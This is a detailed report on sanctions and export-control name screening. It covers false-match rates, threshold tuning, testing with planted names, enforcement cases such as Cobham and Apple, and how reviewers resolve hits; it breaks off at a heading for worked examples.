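The most direct evidence from exporters is a ranking of red flags from a survey that the International Sanctions and Export Control Society, a professional body, presented to BIS in late February 2024. The survey, the society's first of its members on export enforcement, asked how often they met certain red flags that BIS and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network had published in November 2023. The most frequent was a customer with a name or address similar to a listed party's, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trade Group Presents Export Compliance, Enforcement Challenges to BIS*. Wendy Epley, the society's secretary, said that compliance staff face "a number of false positives" and can find it difficult to tell whether a customer is the listed party.

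This is good evidence that exporters regularly run into the problem, but the published account gives no counts, percentages or sample size, so we can't tell whether the most common red flag appears daily or twice a year. That red flag may also rank first partly because software reports similar names automatically, whereas a person has to notice that a buyer is being evasive about the end use.

Universities also export when they ship equipment or share controlled technology with foreign researchers, and some publish more about their screening than companies do. SIU System's *Export Controls Office 2023 Accomplishments* (2023) lists 17,626 restricted-party searches by Southern Illinois University's export office in 2023, and SIU System's *Export Controls Office 2024 Accomplishments* (2024) lists 12,161 for 2024. Neither report gives the number of hits or their outcomes. If between 2 and 8 percent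 of the 2024 searches had produced a hit, the office would have had about 240 to 970 hits to review.

Portland State University tells its staff that most matches turn out to be false, particularly matches of individuals. That fits the arithmetic and the fact that many people share common names, but the university gives no figure. Bethany Nelson of the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 71 universities. Her *2023 Screening Survey Results* (Nelson 2023) details whom they screen, from visa holders to foreign vendors, and how many staff they have, but has no data on hits.

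The trade-software company Descartes surveyed exporters' compliance staff. Its *2019 Denied Party Screening Benchmark Survey in the Supply Chain* (2020) describes a survey of more than 200 companies, but doesn't report a hit rate or the share of hits that were false. The sample may also be smaller than 200, because the percentages in several charts are all rounded multiples of 1/22 and add up to exactly 22 respondents.

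No exporter's hit rate, false share or recall appears to have been published. There also seem to be no published figures on how common listed parties are among exporters' customers, which would allow an estimate from the formula above. Most companies could work out their own hit rate and false share by counting the parties they screened, the parties with a hit and the hits they confirmed. Recall is harder to measure because nobody sees the misses, but researchers have estimated it with invented customers.

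### The origin of "90 to 95 percent"

Vendors and consultants usually say that 90 to 95 percent of hits are false, and sometimes as many as 99 percent, but they quote these figures in place of measurements. The figures come from banking, where they describe a different task. Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* attributes "90 to 95 percent" to a report by the accounting firm PwC and applies it to transaction monitoring systems. These systems look for suspicious patterns of payments, such as a run of deposits just below a reporting limit, and their alerts need not involve a name on any list. PwC's *Productivity process excellence in financial crime compliance* gives a wider range, 90 to 99 percent, also for monitoring.

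Davies gives the same range for sanctions screening that Furst took from PwC for another kind of bank software. The range may have been carried over from one to the other, although Davies could have arrived at it separately, and in either case it did not come from exporters.

Other versions of the figure cannot be traced to a source. *The 95% Problem*, a paper for compliance executives by the vendor BlueVerge, reports that 90 to 99 percent of sanctions alerts are false. It credits "ACAMS commentary", academic and technical reviews, and vendors' analyses from 2024 and 2025, but names none of them. It also says a large bank reported that its system flagged roughly one in three wires and that reviews took about two minutes on average, and it dates the source to 2024–2025. This is almost certainly the unnamed bank in the 2019 *ACAMS Today* article, which gave no source for the figures. That article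 said reviewers cleared most of the flagged wires in less than two minutes, but did not give an average.

The anecdote still offers some of the more informative figures in circulation, because it includes both the share of wires the bank's system flagged (one in three) and the share of those that reviewers cleared (97 percent). Most of the other 3 percent were probably also false matches that took longer to clear. If they were all true matches, 1 percent of all wires at one of the ten largest banks in the United States would have involved sanctioned parties, which is implausible.

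*Getting to Effectiveness*, a study of 19 US banks by their trade association, the Bank Policy Institute, supports that reading. The banks screened wires, customers and related parties for OFAC matches and reported true matches at an overall median of 0.00004 percent. Some had no true customer matches. The institute's summary gives no denominator for the percentage. If it is a share of everything screened, there was one true match in 2.5 million; if it is a share of the hits, true matches were rarer still. The institute wants regulators to reform these requirements, so it has an interest in showing that screening finds little. But unlike most of the numbers above, its figure comes from a survey of named types of institution about their own records.

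Even the better bank figures may not apply to exporters. Banks screen enormous numbers of ordinary domestic payments, and their software often has to search free text, where a street name can trigger a hit. Exporters of sensitive goods have fewer customers, and some listed parties are trying to buy from them. The share of hits that are false could therefore be somewhat lower for an exporter than for a bank, but it would still be very high if listed customers were as rare as in the 50,000-party example.

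### *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

The best-documented case of false matches comes from a court record about consumer credit. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California with his wife to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check through TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit bureaus, and the report carried an alert that his name matched names on OFAC's list. The salesman told Ramirez he was on "a terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car. His wife bought it in her own name.

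The customer, Sergio L. Ramirez, was born in 1976. The alert matched him to two listed men, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. The report contained everything the dealer needed to clear the hit, but the salesman would not look into it further.

TransUnion's supplier compared only first and last names, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (9th Cir. 2020). For other items in a credit report, such as tax liens and bankruptcies, TransUnion required at least one more identifier, such as an address or a birth date. Another customer, Sandra Cortez, had already sued TransUnion in 2005 after a false alert held up her car purchase for hours. In 2010 a different appeals court upheld a verdict in her favor, pointing out that TransUnion could have compared birth dates. OFAC officials wrote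 to the company that October, concerned that a product without rudimentary checks would harm innocent people.

TransUnion began to call the alerts "potential" matches and adjusted the algorithm, among other things by requiring both names to match exactly. The court reports that this reduced the "false-positive rate" from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. The opinion doesn't define the rate. It is very unlikely to be the share of alerts that were false, because TransUnion presented no data showing that any of its matches had ever been correct. It seems to be the share of people screened who received a false alert. On that reading, the company cut its false alerts by about 90 percent, but all the remaining alerts may still have been false. In a file of 50,000 people, 0.5 percent would be 250 alerts.

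Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself. The class consisted of people whom TransUnion had wrongly flagged, who had asked for their credit reports between January and July 2011, and who had received a separate letter about the alert. The number therefore leaves out anyone with a false alert who never asked for a report. A jury awarded the class about $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit reduced to about $40 million.

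In June 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the case by five votes to four. As Howe explains in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*, the majority held that only people who had suffered concrete harm could sue in federal court. The 1,853 class members whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses during the period could sue over its careless matching. The other 6,332 could not, because an inaccurate alert that stayed in TransUnion's files had not concretely harmed them. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that consumers could sue if a right Congress had given each of them was violated.

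The case concerned the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which protects consumers against inaccurate credit reports, so it is of little help to a foreign distributor whose order an exporter has refused. But it is an unusually clear example of name-only matching. The company flagged thousands of people with ordinary names whom a birth date could have ruled out, and it could not point to one listed person it had found.

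### What false matches cost

The most obvious effect of false matches is the time reviewers spend on them. Davies estimates 5 to 20 minutes for each alert, while reviewers at the bank in ACAMS Today needed less than two minutes for most of theirs. The invented exporter's 1,000 false matches would take 33 hours at two minutes each, and 333 hours, or about two months of one person's work, at 20 minutes each. These totals assume a single pass through the customer file and one hit per party. Both figures come from banking, and an exporter that has to write to a distributor abroad for more information may wait days for an answer, even if the work itself takes minutes.

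Figures for total spending cover much more than false matches. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's study employed over 915 people and spent about $173 million on US sanctions compliance, roughly $9 million per bank. Among exporters, one customer of Descartes, which sells screening software, reported saving 500 staff hours a year with it, and another moved 12 full-time employees to other tasks. Descartes describes these savings as time and staff freed from manual compliance work, so they don't show how much of that work came from false matches either.

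The work is hardest on small offices. Of the 69 universities that gave Nelson their staff numbers, 30 had the equivalent of one full-time export-control employee or less. One respondent used to screen all foreign shipments but found that this was becoming a burden on the shipping department. The respondent did not blame false matches in particular, but every hit adds to that kind of burden. An office that responds by screening fewer shipments will miss listed parties it might otherwise have caught.

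False matches also hurt sales. Epley told Export Compliance Daily that verification can take too long when a business opportunity is moving quickly. There seem to be no published figures for how many orders exporters delay or lose this way, or how many innocent customers they turn away for good. A refused customer abroad may never learn the reason, which makes these losses hard to count.

Even a hit that is later cleared can damage an exporter's relationship with a customer. Exporters sometimes ask a customer to sign a statement that it is not the party on the Entity List, or to confirm personal details. Epley described this as "a very touchy situation", since the customer has to defend itself against a suspicion that arose from the spelling of a name. She wants the government to put more identifying information on its lists so that exporters can clear more hits without asking the customer.

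## How thresholds and filters are set and tested

Exporters can change how their software searches the government's lists, but they cannot add birth dates or tax numbers to the lists themselves. A compliance team can change the match threshold, switch to another matching method or drop a list. It can also set the software to ignore generic words, give rare words more weight, or compare countries, addresses and birth dates as well as names. Most of these changes remove false matches but may also make the software miss real ones, which the team won't see unless it tests for them.

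### Choosing a threshold

Suppose an exporter of laboratory equipment screens 20,000 parties, 10 of which are on a list. Ten is probably more than a typical exporter would have, but it makes the misses easier to see. The exporter runs the file through the same software at four thresholds. The results are invented and assume one hit per party.

| Threshold | Hits | True matches | False matches | Misses |
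|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 600 | 9 | 591 | 1 |
| 85 | 240 | 8 | 232 | 2 |
| 90 | 90 | 7 | 83 | 3 |
| 95 | 30 | 4 | 26 | 6 |

Raising the threshold from 80 to 85 removes 359 false matches and adds one miss. Going from 85 to 90 removes another 149 and also adds one miss. The last step removes only 57 and adds three misses, or 19 fewer false matches for each extra miss. At ten minutes a review, the exporter would save about 60 hours for the one extra miss in the first step, but only about three hours for each extra miss in the last.

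Screening misses one listed party at every threshold in the table, perhaps because the party has changed its name. A threshold low enough to find it might flag half the customer file.

The best threshold depends partly on how many hits the staff can review properly. Sixty hours of work costs far less than a penalty that can exceed $300,000, which is a reason to set the threshold well below 80, but reviewers have limited time. The vendor sanctions.io warns in *Configure the Confidence Score Threshold* that a threshold too low for the size of the team can create a backlog that delays true matches along with false ones. Tired reviewers may also clear a hit they should have escalated.

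### Default settings and official guidance

Sanctions.io recommends a default threshold of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. It suggests keeping 0.88 for banks and for trade finance and logistics, and using 0.88 to 0.92 for technology companies and 0.88 to 0.95 for online retailers. The default in LexisNexis' *OFAC & Other Watch Lists Search* is 84 percent, and most of Thomson Reuters' customers choose 80.

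SAP's Global Trade Services software, which many exporters could use to block orders automatically, comes with a far lower setting. According to SAP's *Configuring Address Comparison*, a 50 percent match on the name is enough. SAP's example compares a customer called California Motomarket Ltd. with a listed man called Omar Carillo. The program checks whether each word of the listed name appears inside a word of the customer's name, and finds OMAR inside MOTOMARKET. All four letters match, so OMAR scores 100 percent. Because one of the man's two names matches, the whole name scores 50 percent and produces a hit.

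The exporter could remove this hit by dividing the number of matching letters by the ten letters in "Motomarket", which lowers the word's score to 40 percent. It could also require more than half of the words to match, but then it would miss Carillo if a customer record gave only his surname. An exporter can't compare 50 percent in this program with 88 percent elsewhere, because the first measures the share of words that match and the second may combine a name with a birth date and a country.

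The slider in OFAC's free search tool starts at 100, which OFAC defines as an exact match. An exporter that left it there would find only exact matches, the same fault that BIS alleged in FedEx's software. OFAC declines to recommend a score in the tool's terms of use, *Sanctions List Search*. The International Trade Administration describes the scores in its merged list but gives no cutoff. The Financial Conduct Authority expects the British financial firms it supervises to calibrate their software to their own risks, but it sets no number in *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) or in its follow-up, *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026).

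None of these agencies prescribes a threshold. Exporters are free to choose their own, but they can't defend a poor setting by pointing to an official figure. Sanctions.io advises companies to record the reason for any change and to review the setting at least once a year.

### Matching methods and lists

A stricter matching method excludes accidental resemblances but may also miss misspelled names. *Updates to sanctions*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes a search service with two modes. In "Precise" mode, a search for David Cameron also finds Bruce David Cameron, with a score of 96 percent. But a search for "David Camreon" finds neither man, and "Sani Abatcha" does not find Sani Abacha. "Near" mode also finds names that sound alike, other transcriptions, and long and short forms of a name.

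ComplyAdvantage's default falls somewhere between the two. It allows a one-character difference in a word, but normally only if the words sound broadly alike. This suits transliterated names, but the default could miss a name if a typing error changes how it sounds.

Exporters can also reduce false matches by screening against fewer lists. Screening programs often include lists that have nothing to do with export restrictions, such as the FBI's Most Wanted List or names the vendor has gathered. Dropping such a list removes all its false matches, and the exporter loses no legal protection if the list does not restrict its sales. But if the exporter drops a list that does restrict its sales, the program will miss every customer that appears only on that list, whatever the threshold. The FCA found that some multinational firms had concentrated on US sanctions and paid too little attention to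 British ones.

### Generic words and rare names

SAP recommends leaving words such as "Ltd" and "Corporation" out of the comparison to avoid obviously wrong hits. In its training example, the program drops "Service" from the name "Food for You No. 1 Catering Service" because the user has put that word on the list of ignored words. It also drops "No" and "1" because they are shorter than the three-character minimum. That minimum would be risky for an exporter with Chinese customers, because it would remove both words of a name like Li Wu and leave the program nothing to compare.

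Some of the rules in Oracle's *Entity Matching Rules* strip common prefixes and suffixes and then require two names to share at least two significant words. They would link Hampshire Heritage Developments Ltd with Heritage Development Corporation. Requiring two words avoids hits between companies that share only one, but it can miss a company whose name has only one distinctive word. If the program treated "Microelectronics" as a common business word, such a rule could not find the invented company Tolver Microelectronics even with the name spelled perfectly, and another rule would have to catch it.

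A program can give common words less weight instead of discarding them. In ComplyAdvantage's examples, an exact match on "Muhammad Ali" scores 34. A matching country raises the score to 67, and a matching birth year raises it to 95. An exact match on the much rarer name Concetta Fierravanti-Wells scores 98 without any other information.

This weighting spares reviewers many false matches on common names such as Muhammad Ali. But if a customer with that name is a listed party and the exporter knows only his name, a threshold of 50 would let him through despite the perfect match. The weighting works best for exporters that collect more than names. Companies make up much of an exporter's customer file, and they have no birth year to collect.

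### Countries, addresses and birth dates

Extra data can reduce false matches without lowering recall. In tests reported in Enigma's *OFAC Watchlist Screens*, the documentation for a commercial screening service, the service caught 99.97 percent of listed parties with or without birth dates, but adding birth dates cut the false-positive rate from 5 percent to 0.4 percent. If this rate is the share of unlisted people whom the service flagged, 50,000 unlisted customers would produce 2,500 false matches without birth dates and 200 with them.

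These are the vendor's own figures, and they probably assume that the dates are correct. The FCA found customer files in which the birth date was missing, incomplete or a placeholder. If a clerk enters January 1, 1900 to get past a compulsory field, a program that relies on the date may dismiss a true match.

Filtering by country can also hide true matches. In some searches, Thomson Reuters' program returns a listed party only if its entry gives an address in the country the user entered, or no address at all. This removes companies with the same name that are based elsewhere, but it would also miss a listed company that ordered from a new office in Dubai if the list gave only its address in Shenzhen.

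SAP takes the opposite approach to missing information. If a list entry has no country, the program counts the country as a full match, because the party could be anywhere. This avoids misses caused by incomplete list entries, but it leaves reviewers with hits that a listed country might have ruled out.

### Weak aliases

The publisher of a list can also reduce false matches. OFAC includes nicknames and other broad names in its entries because sanctioned people use them, but some would match a great many innocent customers. Since January 2011 it has labeled these names "weak aliases". OFAC's *Weak Aliases* describes how it chose them. A computer program checked every alias on the Specially Designated Nationals list for five features:

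- few characters
- digits
- words typical of a nickname, as in "Ahmed the Tall"
- a place, as in "Ahmed the Sudanese"
- a very common prefix in a name of only two parts, as in "Mr. Smith"

OFAC's specialists then reviewed each alias that had at least one of these features and decided whether to label it as weak. The entry for an Algerian named Hacene Allane, for example, has several ordinary aliases as well as the weak alias "Hassan the Old". OFAC puts weak aliases in quotation marks in the text version of the list and marks them with a separate code in some of the data files, so software can leave them out.

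OFAC does not generally expect companies to screen for weak aliases, but suggests using them to help confirm a hit that arose from other information. For example, if a customer resembles the listed person Allane and also goes by "Hassan the Old", the nickname is useful evidence, though it would be a poor search term. In a September 2026 revision of its advice on checking matches, OFAC added that a screening tool may exclude weak aliases "as part of a risk-based decision".

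This filter will miss a listed person who orders under a weak alias alone, such as a nickname. The sale would still violate the law, but OFAC generally won't impose a civil penalty if the alias was the only reference to a sanctioned party in the transaction, the company had no other reason to know that one was involved, and the company has a rigorous compliance program. No vendor can offer comparable protection for the other settings in this section.

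The policy covers OFAC's lists and penalties, so an exporter can't rely on it when leaving aliases out of a search of BIS's lists. Vendors may also apply the label "weak alias" to more names than OFAC does. In *Weak AKAs*, Castellum.AI describes a switch that turns weak aliases on or off, and says the company also creates weak aliases of its own, such as "Usmanov" for Alisher Burkhanovich Usmanov. Customers should check whether such a switch would also hide names that OFAC never labeled as weak.

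### Testing with planted names

Few companies can judge their settings by counting the listed parties they have caught, because a company may catch none whether its software is good or bad. In 2024–25, 95 percent of the British financial firms that reported using automated or repeated screening had found no true match among their clients since 2022, according to the FCA.

A tester can plant listed names in a test file and count how many the system finds. Some names are copied exactly, and others are altered by adding a typing error, reversing the word order, dropping a word, changing a company suffix or using another transliteration. If the system finds 170 of 200 planted names, its recall on the test is 85 percent. It helps to count the results for each kind of change separately, as Huyut did with the Turkish spellings.

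Planted test names should pass through the same steps as a real order. At one British wholesale bank, a faulty link between internal systems left a set of transactions unscreened for a long time. A tester who typed names directly into the screening program would not have found the fault. Even a thorough test measures recall only for the changes to names that the tester thought of.

A customer's documents are one useful source of changes. Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the Treasury, fined the Bank of Scotland £160,000 over an account it had opened for a sanctioned person. According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), the bank processed 24 payments to or from the account, worth £77,383.39, between February 8 and February 24, 2023. The customer's passport and the British list transliterated the name from Cyrillic differently, and the software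 failed to match the two spellings, according to *United Kingdom* (2026), a summary by the law firm Duane Morris.

### What the FCA found

The FCA built a tool to run test names through the screening systems of firms it supervises. Its 2023 findings covered more than 90 firms, including banks, insurers and payment companies. Most could show that their software checked for variations in names, and several could show how they had tested and tuned their thresholds. The FCA also found that some systems were so sensitive that false matches overwhelmed busy teams and made errors more likely, while others missed sanctioned people after even minor changes to their names. Some systems could not produce an alert for certain names on the British list, and some of the firms could not reasonably justify leaving those names out.

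Several firms relied on an outside vendor without understanding how it had calibrated the software or when it updated the lists, so they could not tell whether they were missing names or getting too many false matches. The FCA found both kinds of bad calibration. It did not say how many firms had each or publish the test scores, so its findings do not show which is more common.

The FCA's 2026 follow-up drew on work with more than 150 firms since February 2022. In the tests, 90 percent of alerts identified the right sanctioned party when names matched exactly, and 75 percent did when the spelling differed slightly. As the FCA words them, these figures are shares of the alerts rather than measures of recall. They may leave out planted names that produced no alert, in which case recall would be lower.

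The FCA's list of reasons why systems missed planted test names is useful to anyone designing a test, because a test that included only misspelled two-word names would have caught none of these faults. Titles such as "Sir" can lower a score if only one of the two records has them, and the FCA found cases in which this pushed a match below the threshold. Some systems excluded one-word names and names with digits by default. Some long names exceeded a character limit and failed without producing an alert. In several cases the firm had to ask its vendor why a planted name had been missed.

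### Sampling below the threshold and retesting

A team can test the system with planted names, which are invented variants. It can also see how the system handles real customers' names by lowering the threshold for a day and reviewing some of the extra hits. Sanctions.io recommends reviewing such near misses before changing the setting.

If the laboratory exporter lowered its threshold from 85 to 80, it would get 360 more hits, one of them a true match. A random sample of 60 of these hits would have only a one-in-six chance of including it. A sample with no true matches is therefore weak evidence that there are none below the threshold, though it may show a pattern, such as a suffix that keeps lowering scores. Reviewing all 360 hits once would take about 60 hours and would find the customer behind the true match.

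A good test result can also go out of date when the settings, lists or software change. SAP tells users to rebuild the program's search indexes after every change to the screening settings and after every list update. ComplyAdvantage warns that scores may change when it updates its model, and OFAC recommends baseline checks whenever it changes its search tool. A company can run the same set of planted names before and after each change. If a name's score drops from 91 to 78, someone should find out why before the new version goes into use.

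In a recent case involving customers' locations, the online broker TradeStation served customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea for nearly a year, from June 2021 to June 2022, after a series of failures in its compliance controls went unnoticed. OFAC (2026) counted 481 apparent violations, which TradeStation settled for $1,110,661. Several of the company's technical controls did not work as designed, and Paul Hastings' *OFAC settlement highlights importance of testing and auditing sanctions compliance controls* lists a lack of oversight by compliance staff as another cause.

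### Cobham's "fuzzy" search

In June 2014 Metelics, a subsidiary of the aerospace and defense supplier Cobham, agreed to sell 6,900 switches and 6,900 switch limiters, worth $1,123,182 in total, to a Russian company, Almaz Antey Telecommunications, through a Canadian distributor. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 27, 2018*, Metelics screened the order on June 19 and June 27 and got warnings about Russia in general but none about the buyer, which was not yet under sanctions. Metelics did not have enough stock for the whole order, so it shipped goods worth $377,860 on June 27 and left the rest for later.

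On July 16 OFAC listed Joint-Stock Company Concern Almaz-Antey, which owned 51 percent of the buyer. Under OFAC's ownership rule, the sanctions now covered the buyer too, although the list did not name it. Metelics screened the order again on July 31, and this time the software returned no warnings about the buyer. The director of global trade compliance relied on that result and approved the second shipment, worth $745,322. That October a Russian distributor ordered 20 samples for the same buyer. Metelics screened the parties again, found nothing, and sent the samples in December 2014 and January 2015, invoicing each shipment at $10.

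Cobham had set its outside vendor's software to "fuzzy" so that it would detect partial matches, but the software still returned only entries that contained every word of the search. The search for "Almaz Antey Telecom" therefore missed the listed name, which did not include "Telecom".

A lower threshold would not have overcome that rule, and replacing the rule with plain edit distance would not have helped much. "Almaz Antey Telecom" has 19 characters, eight more than "Almaz Antey", which gives a similarity of 0.58. The token-set method would have scored the pair at 100 out of 100.

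A company that was negotiating to buy Metelics noticed the July shipment. Cobham investigated, reported the violations to OFAC and settled for $87,507. The statutory maximum was $1,990,644, and OFAC had started from a base penalty of $125,010. OFAC faulted Metelics for missing warning signs when the buyer's name was nearly the same as its listed parent's, and noted that "Almaz" and "Antey" are uncommon words. It also treated the companies' size and sophistication, the compliance director's approval, the benefit to Russia's defense industry and earlier compliance failures as aggravating factors. It treated Cobham's cooperation, its new software and the fact that the main order had begun before the sanctions applied as mitigating factors.

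The law firm Paul, Weiss thought OFAC might once have closed a case like Cobham's with a cautionary letter, since the company had screened every shipment and the fault was in a vendor's software. The firm's *OFAC Reaches Settlement with Cobham Holdings, Inc* (2018) advises companies to test their software periodically and to avoid settings that require all words to match. A single test using a listed name with one extra word would have exposed the problem.

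### Apple and the Slovenian suffix

Apple had done business with SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company, since 2008. On February 24, 2015, OFAC listed SIS and its majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic, as narcotics traffickers. Apple screened its app developers against the new entries the same day and found no matches. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019*, Apple later explained that its screening tool had failed to match "SIS DOO", the name in its own records, with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. The suffix is the Slovenian equivalent of "LLC".

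Apple had other information that could have revealed the match. The address in its records was the same as the one on the list, but this did not produce a hit. Its records also listed Stjepanovic's full name as the administrator of the SIS account, but Apple screened only people it had recorded as developers.

Two months after the listing, Apple let SIS transfer some of its apps to a company formed days after the sanctions took effect. In September 2015 SIS transferred the rest to another company, whose owner took over the account and replaced the banking details with his own. No one at Apple reviewed these changes or screened the account again. Apple identified SIS in February 2017, after improving its tool, and stopped payments on the SIS account, but for several more months it kept paying the company that had received the first group of apps.

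Apple made 47 payments connected with the apps and collected $1,152,868 from customers over 54 months. It reported the violations itself and settled for $466,912, against a statutory maximum of $74,331,860. OFAC found that the number of violations, their duration and the multiple points of failure showed "reckless disregard" for US sanctions. It also criticized Apple for acting too slowly after identifying SIS. Apple reconfigured its screening tool to handle capital letters, spelling variations and each country's business suffixes, and began reviewing the tool's logic every year. It also started screening the people and banks that receive developers' payments.

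Edit distance shows why cleaning the names was better than lowering the threshold. If the program is case-sensitive, "SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o." are six edits apart over ten characters, a similarity of 0.40. Converting both to capitals raises the similarity to 0.70, and then deleting the periods makes the names identical. Replacing the periods with spaces instead, as Colorado's business register does, would raise it only to 0.78. OFAC's notice also quotes the list entry in capitals, so the periods may have caused more of the trouble than the lowercase letters.

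Apple would have needed a threshold of 40 to catch SIS without cleaning the names, and that threshold would have flagged a very large number of innocent developers. With the names cleaned, it could have set the threshold at 95 and still caught SIS. Ignoring the suffix would also produce a perfect match, but only on the letters "SIS", which other companies may share. Comparing addresses would then separate most of those companies from the one in Slovenia.

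The laboratory exporter could improve in the same way. With its present software and data, it can reduce its 232 false matches at a threshold of 85 only by accepting more misses. If it handled suffixes properly and added its customers' countries and registration numbers, it might have 90 false matches and one miss instead of two at the same threshold. These numbers are also invented, but the change is in the same direction as in Enigma's test, where adding birth dates removed more than nine-tenths of the false matches and left recall unchanged.

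## How reviewers decide whether a hit is real

With its threshold at 85, the laboratory exporter has 240 hits to review, 8 of which are true matches. A reviewer can't identify those 8 from the match scores, because an unlisted company can score higher than a listed one that spells its name differently from the list entry. The reviewer has to compare what the exporter knows about each customer with the details in the entry.

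The exporter first puts the order on hold. BIS's *Lists of Parties of Concern* requires further due diligence on an apparent match before the sale goes ahead. The hold should cover software downloads and technical drawings as well as physical goods, because sending software or drawings abroad can also be an export.

The reviewer then checks which list the entry came from. This is the first of the six steps OFAC recommends. OFAC gives no guidance on hits from another agency's list and refers companies to that agency.

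### Comparing the customer with the list entry

The University of North Carolina has a written procedure for staff who review hits in its screening program, Visual Compliance. They first compare the type of party, and clear the hit if they searched for a person and the program returned a ship or a company. Next they compare the full name, and clear a hit on a person unless both the first and last names match. If someone has two legal surnames, both must match. This rule would probably have cleared Sergio Ramirez, the car buyer in the TransUnion case, because the two listed men each had a second surname that Ramirez did not share.

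Both quick checks can also clear a true match. A listed man may order through a company that bears his name, and OFAC's ownership rule may extend the sanctions to that company, or he may leave his second surname off the order form. OFAC's 2015 advice, much like the university's, was to treat a match as invalid if the types differed or only one of several names matched, unless the company had other reason to suspect a violation. Since revising its advice in September 2026, OFAC has treated a partial name match as one consideration among several and told reviewers to compare every detail in the entry with what they know about the customer.

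For a person, those details may include a birth date, place of birth, nationality, passport number and address. The university lets its staff clear a hit if such details differ, but a different birth date is much better evidence of a false match than a different address or passport number, because people move house and renew passports.

Reviewers can roughly estimate how much a birth date helps distinguish true matches from false ones. Suppose all 240 of the laboratory exporter's hits concern people, so the odds of a true match start at 8 to 232, or 1 to 29. If birth dates are spread evenly over 40 years, an innocent namesake has about a 1 in 14,600 chance of sharing the listed person's date. A matching date therefore multiplies the odds by 14,600, to about 500 to 1 in favor of a true match. A matching birth year multiplies them by only 40, giving a 58 percent chance of a true match. If 2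 percent of true matches have a wrong date somewhere in the records, a different date lowers the odds to about 1 to 1,450.

A second matching detail makes a hit more likely to be real only if it is independent of the first. For instance, a web address made from the company's name adds little evidence beyond the name itself.

A registration number is the closest thing a company has to a birth date, but many list entries lack one, so reviewers often use addresses instead. A different address does little to clear a company, because the same license requirements apply to a listed party wherever it is, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016). A matching address is not conclusive either, because several businesses may register at one address, as OFAC points out. However, BIS treats sharing an address with a listed party as a red flag.

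### Asking the customer

If public records do not settle the question, the reviewer can ask the customer for documents. OFAC suggests a birth certificate, a driver's license or a company's registration papers. Some exporters ask for an attestation, a signed statement that the customer is not the listed party. Wendy Epley called this request touchy in her interview with Export Compliance Daily.

A customer's attestation that it is not the listed party is weak evidence, because a listed party buying under another name would sign one too. It is most useful when it gives the customer's owners, officers and registration number, which the reviewer can check against other sources.

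Fuller list entries, which Epley also wanted, would spare exporters some of these questions. The Treasury has begun to provide them for OFAC's lists. In July 2026 it improved the identifying information in 22 entries, removed 84 people and entities, and resolved 18 sets of duplicates, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*. Some of the removed entries were more than 20 years old and had too little information for effective screening. The improved entries are about one in a thousand on the merged list, and the change did not affect BIS's own lists, so exporters will still have to ask many customers awkward questions.

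### BIS's answer on near matches

BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions Address Screening* (August 2024) treats a near match between a customer's name or address and one on the Entity List as a red flag that calls for detailed due diligence. The exporter should determine whether any party to the sale is the listed one by examining factors such as the company's name, address, corporate officers, business activities and contact information. BIS suggests checking the company's website and searching the internet. It kept this answer when it updated its Entity List FAQs in November 2025.

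BIS generally considers minor differences between a listed address and the one on the export paperwork immaterial, so exporters should treat the addresses as a match. It adds that such differences matter more when the license requirement applies to the address itself, as with the high-risk addresses on the Entity List. BIS gives four fictitious pairs of addresses that it would still count as matches.

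| What differs | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Type of road | Hopewell Building, 123 Queens Road East, Hong Kong | Hopewell Building, 123 Queens Street East, Hong Kong |
| Style of room and floor number | Suite 3, 4/F, 123 Main Street, Hong Kong | Room 03, 4th Floor, 123 Main Street, Hong Kong |
| Spelling and spacing of the road name | Suite 2, Commodore Building, 123 FaYuen street, Hong Kong | Suite 2, Commodore Building, 123 Fa-Yuan Street, Hong Kong |
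| Missing building name | Room 4, 10/F, Commodore Building, 123 FaYuen Street, Mongkok, Hong Kong | Room 4, 10/F, 123 FaYuen Street, Mongkok, Hong Kong |

Software may miss some of these. The second pair has an edit similarity of 0.72, so a program that uses edit distance with a threshold of 0.80 would not match two addresses that BIS considers the same.

In cases its examples do not cover, BIS tells exporters to treat two addresses "as matches" if they cannot confidently rule out a match because of variations in spelling or in details such as the room number. Exporters that have difficulty deciding should seek official guidance from BIS.

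BIS wrote this default for addresses, not names. The "Know Your Customer" guidance leads to much the same result for a similar name, since it advises against proceeding while a concern remains.

The opposite default would be to clear every hit unless the evidence proves it true. Suppose the laboratory exporter's reviewers can settle 205 of their 240 hits, 200 as false matches and 5 as true ones. Of the 35 that remain uncertain, 3 are true. If the exporter cleared all 35, it would ship to three listed parties. If it applied BIS's default, it would ship to none of the 35, but it would treat 32 unlisted customers as listed, or about 11 for every listed party it stopped.

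This heavy burden would fall mostly on small companies in countries with poor public registers, which may have no easy way to prove who they are. But clearing unresolved matches by default has a worse flaw. The customer controls much of the evidence, so a listed party could get its order cleared by not answering questions. The exporter would also have less reason to ask, since anything it learned could only count against the sale.

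Treating a customer as listed, which is BIS's default, doesn't always mean refusing the order. BIS explained in its 2024 guidance to banks that a bank can resolve this kind of red flag by confirming that the item is not subject to US export rules, that the listed party's license requirement does not cover it, or that BIS has authorized the sale. An exporter can check the same points.

OFAC leaves more to the company's judgment than BIS does. A company may proceed if it can "reasonably determine the match is not valid". If several details match and nothing rules the match out, OFAC recommends that the company weigh all the information and decide based on risk. So OFAC does not endorse clearing matches by default either, but it has no equivalent of BIS's instruction about unresolved differences.

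### Two hits worked through

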